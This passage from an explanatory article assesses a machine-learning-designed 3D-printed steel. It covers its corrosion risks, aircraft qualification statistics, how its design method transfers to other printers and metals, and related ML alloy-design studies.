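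Protecting the new steel from rust could worsen hydrogen damage. Ships often carry zinc blocks that corrode in place of the steel, but these can produce hydrogen on the steel's surface, as can some plating processes. The steel's strengthening particles could help by trapping hydrogen, but its austenite could do harm because it can hold a lot of hydrogen. When strain turns the austenite into brittle martensite, that hydrogen can pass into the martensite.

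Laboratories can test for all this by pulling samples very slowly in salt water, or by holding cracked samples under load for weeks, with and without zinc protection. These tests matter more for marine parts than another measurement of average corrosion.

### Qualification for aircraft

Even good results from one laboratory wouldn't be enough to qualify the steel. Aircraft designers in the United States commonly take strengths from the handbook *Metallic Materials Properties Development and Standardization* (MMPDS), which the Federal Aviation Administration accepts. Its strictest values, called A-basis, are strengths that at least 99% of the metal should exceed, with 95% confidence. They normally require at least 100 tensile tests on metal from at least ten separately melted batches, or 299 tests if the results don't fit a standard statistical curve.

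If 1% of the metal is weaker than some level, the chance that *n* random samples all exceed that level is 0.99ⁿ. This chance first falls below 5% at *n* = 299, so the weakest of 299 samples is a safe design value with 95% confidence.

The fewer samples are tested, the lower the strength that designers can safely assume. The new steel's yield strength is 1,502 ± 33 MPa. If 33 MPa is the standard deviation of three samples, the usual formula for normally distributed results gives a safe value of only about 1,150 MPa. With the same average and spread from 100 samples, it would be about 1,410 MPa. Three samples from one print also can't show how much the steel varies between powder batches or machines. Zhang and colleagues consider such variability an obstacle to wider use of printed martensitic steels.

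Besides tensile strength, the handbook covers compression, shear and the pressure a bolt can put on the edge of its hole. These usually need fewer tests than tensile strength does. Parts in which a crack would be dangerous also need data on fatigue, crack growth and fracture toughness. Because the properties of printed metal depend heavily on how it was made, the manufacturer must settle on the powder, machine, laser settings and heat treatment before collecting the data. A significant change to any of them can mean repeating some of the tests.

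### Developments since April 2026

As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public reports of further tests, patents, powder suppliers or industrial trials for the steel. Mobility Engineering's *Generating a New Class of Ultra-High-Strength Ductility Steel for 3D Printing* (2026) came out in August, but its abstract repeats the claims in the journal's April release. *AI-Designed 3D-Printed Steel* profiles Carpenter Technology, an American maker of alloys and printing powders, as an investment, but reports no link between the company and the new steel.

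No patent is visible, but the team may have applied for one. Patent offices usually publish applications about 18 months after filing, so one filed shortly before the paper appeared might not be public until the autumn of 2027. Eight months is too short for most long corrosion tests or a full qualification programme, but in that time another laboratory could have ordered a batch of powder, printed notched bars and measured the steel's impact energy.

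## Using the method on other printers and metals

The Hengyang team acknowledges two limits on reusing its method. Data from one printing process often don't fit another, and anyone who moves to a new class of metal has to screen the features again. Both problems are common in this field. Several groups have tried to get around them by building more knowledge of metallurgy into their software or by letting it learn from each new print.

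### Why a model for one printer can mislead on another

The 81 features describe only the recipe, so a model without extra inputs for the printer would predict the same strength for LDED and LPBF prints of the same steel.

The two versions of the steel start to differ as the metal freezes. Faster cooling makes the cells in the freezing metal narrower, and a formula fitted to stainless steel estimates their width:

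*d* = 80 / *R*^0.33

*d* is in micrometres and *R* is the cooling rate in degrees a second. At 10,000 degrees a second, a plausible rate for LDED, the cells are about 3.8 micrometres wide. At a million, typical of LPBF, they are about 0.8. The time atoms need to spread out evenly rises with the square of the distance, so nickel and manganese would even out about 20 times faster in the LPBF metal during the same heat treatment. The steel could then end up with a different amount of austenite, the phase that probably helps it stretch.

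In LPBF, later layers also reheat the metal less deeply, so a part would probably enter the furnace with fewer precipitates. Six hours at 480°C should reduce the difference, because the new steel gains about 400 MPa of its strength during that treatment. Its recipe may therefore transfer to another printer better than one that relies only on the heat of printing.

One alloy of that second type varied widely even on the same kind of printer. In *Additive manufacturing metallurgy guided machine learning design of versatile alloys*, Su, Chen and colleagues (2025) printed a single recipe with several LDED strategies. Its yield strength ranged from 1,062 to 1,769 MPa and its uniform elongation from 2.1 to 11.7%. The 707 MPa range in yield strength is about four times the difference between the two Hengyang steels. X-ray measurements described in Paul Scherrer Institute's *Machine Learning Accelerates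 Alloy Design for Additive Manufacturing* confirmed that the alloy's inner structure changed with the printing conditions.

A team could adapt a model with fairly little new testing by printing a few recipes on both machines and measuring the difference. Suppose the LPBF samples were always 80 MPa stronger. Adding 80 MPa to each prediction would correct the model, and the best recipe would stay the same. If the gap varied from recipe to recipe, the ranking could change, and the team would have to run the search again.

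*Robustness of machine learning predictions for Fe-Co-Ni alloys* (Padhy, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of check for magnetic alloys. The researchers used three methods to make each of two compositions that machine learning had selected for strong magnetism, hardness and a high Curie temperature (the point above which a magnet loses its magnetism). Curie temperature depends mostly on which atoms are present, so predictions of it should hold across methods better than predictions of hardness, which also depends on how the atoms are arranged. The new steel's mechanical properties are more like hardness in this respect.

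### Why a new metal needs new features

A feature that works for steel, such as atomic size mismatch, can measure something quite different in another metal. Copper atoms are almost the same size as iron atoms but much smaller than aluminium atoms, so a copper atom adds about 13 times as much to the sum inside the mismatch formula when it replaces an aluminium atom as when it replaces an iron atom. Most of the new steel's mismatch comes from carbon, which aluminium alloys hardly contain. The feature might still be useful in a model for aluminium, but its success in steel is not evidence that it would be.

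Some inputs also don't apply to every metal. The temperature at which martensite starts to form is informative for a hard steel, but ordinary aluminium alloys don't form martensite.

Screening the features again takes little time once the data exist, but collecting good data is harder. *Machine learning—enabled design of sustainable alloys considering real-world constraints* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used roughly a thousand entries on magnesium alloys from the literature and the team's own experiments. About half of the entries were missing the precipitate type, 88% the amount and 90% the size. The researchers therefore built one model without precipitate data and a second on the smaller set of alloys that had these data. The second was more accurate for alloys with precipitates.

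A steel team with such data could give its model the size of the copper particles directly, but it would still have to find a treatment that produces particles of that size. Li and colleagues had their software suggest a processing route for each candidate based on the most similar alloys already made. This is practical, but it favours familiar routes over new ones.

### Building printing into the design

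Most high-performance nickel alloys designed for casting tend to form tiny cracks when printed by LPBF, according to *Large Language Model‐Informed Dual‐Track AI Framework for the Synergistic Design*. Researchers led by Northeastern University in China tried to avoid this by choosing the alloy and the print settings together. Stevenson (2026), in *Knowledge Guided AI Designs Stronger, More Printable Metal Alloys*, describes their system as a neural network built around a map of known relationships, such as which settings and elements affect how the metal freezes.

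In a graph attention network, each variable is a point on a map. It receives information from the variables linked to it, and training adjusts how much weight each link gets. The researchers base the links on existing knowledge of metallurgy, so the software doesn't have to learn every link from a small dataset.

They needed that help because they had only 142 samples of five nickel alloys, all printed by LDED. They could learn a good deal about print settings from these samples but little about chemistry. With only five alloys, even a linear model can be used to estimate the effects of at most four independent changes in composition. Any search among new recipes therefore had to rely heavily on the map.

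The network also estimates how uncertain its predictions are. Some of the uncertainty comes from the measurements, since pores are spread unevenly and microscope images of different spots may differ. More comes from a lack of similar samples. A genetic algorithm searched for recipes and settings with few predicted defects while avoiding combinations with high uncertainty.

The researchers then printed the chosen nickel alloy at about 1,500 watts and 10 millimetres a second. Defects covered 0.037 to 0.133% of the area they examined. At room temperature, the alloy had a tensile strength of 1,307 MPa and an elongation of 22.2%. It kept half of that strength at 900°C. The new steel is stronger at room temperature but would be far too soft to use at 900°C.

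The team applied the same approach to aluminium, using 163 samples from the literature and LPBF instead of LDED. The best print of the resulting alloy had 0.03% defects. Stevenson suggests that the approach might work for other alloys too, and success in two such different metals is encouraging. Because the aluminium design used its own dataset, it is evidence that the way of building the model works for another metal and printing process, but not that a model trained on LDED prints can predict LPBF ones. Designing the same alloys without the map would show how much the map contributed.

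Su and colleagues brought in printing differently. As in the design of A*STAR's printed steel, an earlier project led by Chaolin Tan, who also led this one, they trained fast models to reproduce thermodynamic simulations. This time the models predicted four quantities that matter during printing:

- **Freezing range** is the gap between the temperatures at which the alloy starts and finishes freezing. A wide gap leaves thin films of liquid between crystals while the metal is already shrinking.
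- **Hot cracking susceptibility** estimates how easily that shrinkage tears the metal open.
- **Growth restriction factor** measures how strongly the dissolved elements slow the growth of crystals, which gives more of them time to form and makes them finer.
- **Carbide precipitation speed** matters because the heat from later layers lasts only briefly.

The growth restriction factor is easy to write down:

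*Q* = Σ *mᵢcᵢ*(*kᵢ* − 1)

Here *cᵢ* is the percentage of element *i*, and *mᵢ* is the change in the alloy's freezing point for each percent of that element. *kᵢ* is the element's concentration in the newly frozen solid divided by its concentration in the liquid. An element with the same concentration in both has a *k* of 1 and adds nothing.

This approach doesn't need data from earlier tensile tests, so it avoids mixing published results from different laboratories and printers. But it can't predict strength directly, so the researchers had to print their alloy to find out how strong it was. The wide range of results shows how much the strength depended on factors other than the recipe.

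### Learning from each print

The Hengyang team appears to have trained its models, run one search and printed the best candidate. A Washington State University group instead updated its model after every pair of prints. *Discovery of Feasible 3D Printing Configurations for Metal Alloys* (Fadhel, Zuckschwerdt and colleagues, 2026) describes the group's search for printer settings rather than an alloy recipe. The group wanted to print GRCop-42, a copper alloy that NASA developed for rocket engines, by LDED with a laser of at most 1,000 watts. Most users print it at 2,000 to 4,000 watts because copper reflects infrared light and quickly conducts heat away from the melt pool.

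The group's metallurgists had already tried 37 combinations of settings over several months, and all failed. The software could vary the powder feed, gas flow, scan speed, layer height and the thickness of the nickel alloy underneath. The ranges and steps the experts allowed give 100 × 15 × 29 × 46 × 51 combinations, or about 102 million, for each laser power. The experts also ruled out combinations that made no physical sense.

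To estimate the chance that an untested combination would work, the model used the results of the five most similar ones already tested. The search then scored each candidate:

score = *p* + *E*

*p* is the estimated chance of success. *E* is the number of successes the group could expect from its remaining prints once it knew the result of this one.

An invented example shows why *E* matters. Suppose the group has two prints left. Candidate A has a 30% chance of working and resembles nothing else. Candidate B has a 25% chance, but if it works, a similar candidate's chance rises to 60%. Printing A and then B gives 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55 expected successes. Printing B first, followed by the similar candidate if B works or A if it fails, gives 0.25 + (0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.30) = 0.625. B is therefore the better first print, though A would be better if the group had only one print left.

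The group could make up to ten prints at each of four laser powers. Six of the 40 combinations worked, with at least one at each power, and the project took three months. The last column of the table gives laser power divided by scan speed.

| Laser power (W) | Scan speed (mm/min) | Layer height (mm) | Laser energy per mm of track (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | 750 | 0.20 | 76 |
| 700 | 1,600 | 0.11 | 26 |
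| 600 | 1,600 | 0.49 | 23 |
| 600 | 1,550 | 0.17 | 23 |
| 600 | 1,600 | 0.11 | 23 |
| 500 | 250 | 0.30 | 120 |

Fadhel and colleagues conclude that a very high scan speed and thin layers were the key to success. Their results only partly support this, since the prints at 950 and 500 watts used much lower scan speeds and one at 600 watts had nearly the thickest layers allowed. Energy per millimetre doesn't explain the six successful prints either, because it varied fivefold among them. Three of the six used the highest scan speed the experts permitted, so faster settings may also work.

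The improvement is unlikely to be luck. If the software's choices had been no better than the experts', the chance of all six successes falling among its 40 prints rather than the earlier 37 would be about 1.6%. However, the software had those 37 failures to learn from. The paper compares the software's search with testing all 100 million combinations, which nobody would do. A fairer comparison would give the experts another 40 prints, or test 40 random combinations within the same limits. Success here also means only that the group obtained solid samples with few defects. The group didn't report their strength.

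Steel designers could use the same kind of loop. *Artificial intelligence-guided design of high-entropy materials from bulk to nanoscale* describes a version called active learning, in which researchers test the candidate expected to improve the model most, add the result to the data and train the model again. One way to find that candidate is to train several models and see where their predictions differ most.

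This reverses the Northeastern team's caution. Suppose a model predicts a strength of 1,700 ± 20 MPa for one steel and 1,680 ± 150 MPa for another, where the second number is a standard deviation. A team that can make only one print should usually choose the first. A team with ten prints might start with the second, which has about a 21% chance of exceeding 1,800 MPa. Even a poor result would correct the model where its predictions are least certain. With only one round, any error in the model carries over into the final recipe.

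Repeated testing costs more for recipes than for printer settings because a new recipe usually needs new powder. Even when only the settings change, 40 prints cost between $40,000 and $60,000, plus powder, at the prices Fadhel and colleagues give for running the printer and analysing samples. LDED makes repeated tests of recipes easier because a printer with two powder feeders can mix metals as it builds. The Hengyang laboratory had already mixed copper powder into 431 stainless steel for its earlier work, so it could have tested several copper contents in successive rounds without ordering a new alloy each time.

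### How metallurgy narrowed two other searches

An alloy from Xi'an Jiaotong University is much stronger than the new steel and stretches much further. Sohail, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Machine-learning design of ductile FeNiCoAlTa alloys with high strength*, used machine learning that incorporated metallurgical knowledge to design Fe₃₅Ni₂₉Co₂₁Al₁₂Ta₃, where the numbers are percentages of atoms. One version has a yield strength of 1,800 MPa and a uniform elongation of 25%. The highest reported yield strength is 1,950 MPa, with 15% uniform elongation.

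That 25% is remarkable given the rule for necking. At that point the sample's cross-section has shrunk by a fifth, so the true stress is at least 2,250 MPa, and the metal must still be hardening by more than 22 MPa for every further 1% of stretch. The researchers credit two kinds of particle. Very many tiny particles, whose atoms line up with those of the surrounding metal, make the alloy strong. Much larger particles have the same crystal pattern as the new steel's nickel-aluminium particles but contain more elements, which lowers the energy needed to disturb their ordered arrangement. Dislocations can therefore enter the larger particles and pile up inside, which keeps the alloy hardening.

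This is a success for machine learning guided by metallurgy, but it solves a different problem from the Hengyang team's. At the 2024 prices used for the other steels, the nickel and cobalt alone would cost about $10.60 per kilogram of alloy, ten times as much as all the elements in the new steel, and tantalum is expensive too. The alloy also appears to get its structure from conventional processing, so a printed version might not have the same properties.

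In 2025, researchers at MIT reported an aluminium alloy designed to take advantage of a printer's fast cooling. It contains small amounts of erbium, zirconium, nickel, yttrium and ytterbium. The researchers first narrowed the search to elements that form very small, stable particles when aluminium freezes quickly. Machine learning then led them to the alloy after about 40 recipes, when they might otherwise have had to simulate more than a million combinations. Printed by LPBF, the alloy was about five times as strong as the same recipe cast in a mould. Slow cooling in a mould lets the particles grow large, so a model trained on castings would probably not have recommended the alloy.

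### What another team could reuse

The table shows how much another team could reuse from each of the five stages in the Hengyang team's diagram, which Manufactur3D reprints.

| Stage | Same type of steel on an LPBF printer | A different metal |
|---|---|---|
| Building the dataset | Keep the LDED data, but add LPBF tests and inputs for the printer | Start again |
| Screening the features | Repeat with the enlarged dataset | Repeat, probably with some new features |
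| SHAP analysis | Repeat; the same elements may come out | Repeat; the list of elements no longer applies |
| Search with NSGA-III | Keep the program and most goals, but replace the models | Keep the program, but set new goals and limits |
| Printing and testing | Repeat | Repeat |

Most of the method's reusable parts take little time. Anyone can use the tables of atomic radii, the formulas that turn them into features, SHAP and NSGA-III, and a computer can rerun the calculations in hours or days. The measurements take months and carry over least, so a laboratory designing a titanium alloy this way would save little by starting from the Hengyang team's trained models.

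The limits and goals also need rethinking. A minimum chromium content makes sense for stainless steel but not for aluminium, which is protected by a film of its own oxide. Print settings don't transfer reliably either. In their study of printed 316L, Zhang and colleagues warn that fixed settings optimized for one case make it harder to extend a process to new designs and materials.

Someone who only wants to print the new steel on an LPBF machine could skip most of this. They could order the published recipe as a finer powder, find settings that print it without cracks or large pores, and temper samples at three temperatures for three times each. Testing three samples per treatment would take 27 tensile tests. If none of the nine treatments came close to 1,713 MPa and 15.5%, it would be worth collecting LPBF data and searching for a new recipe.
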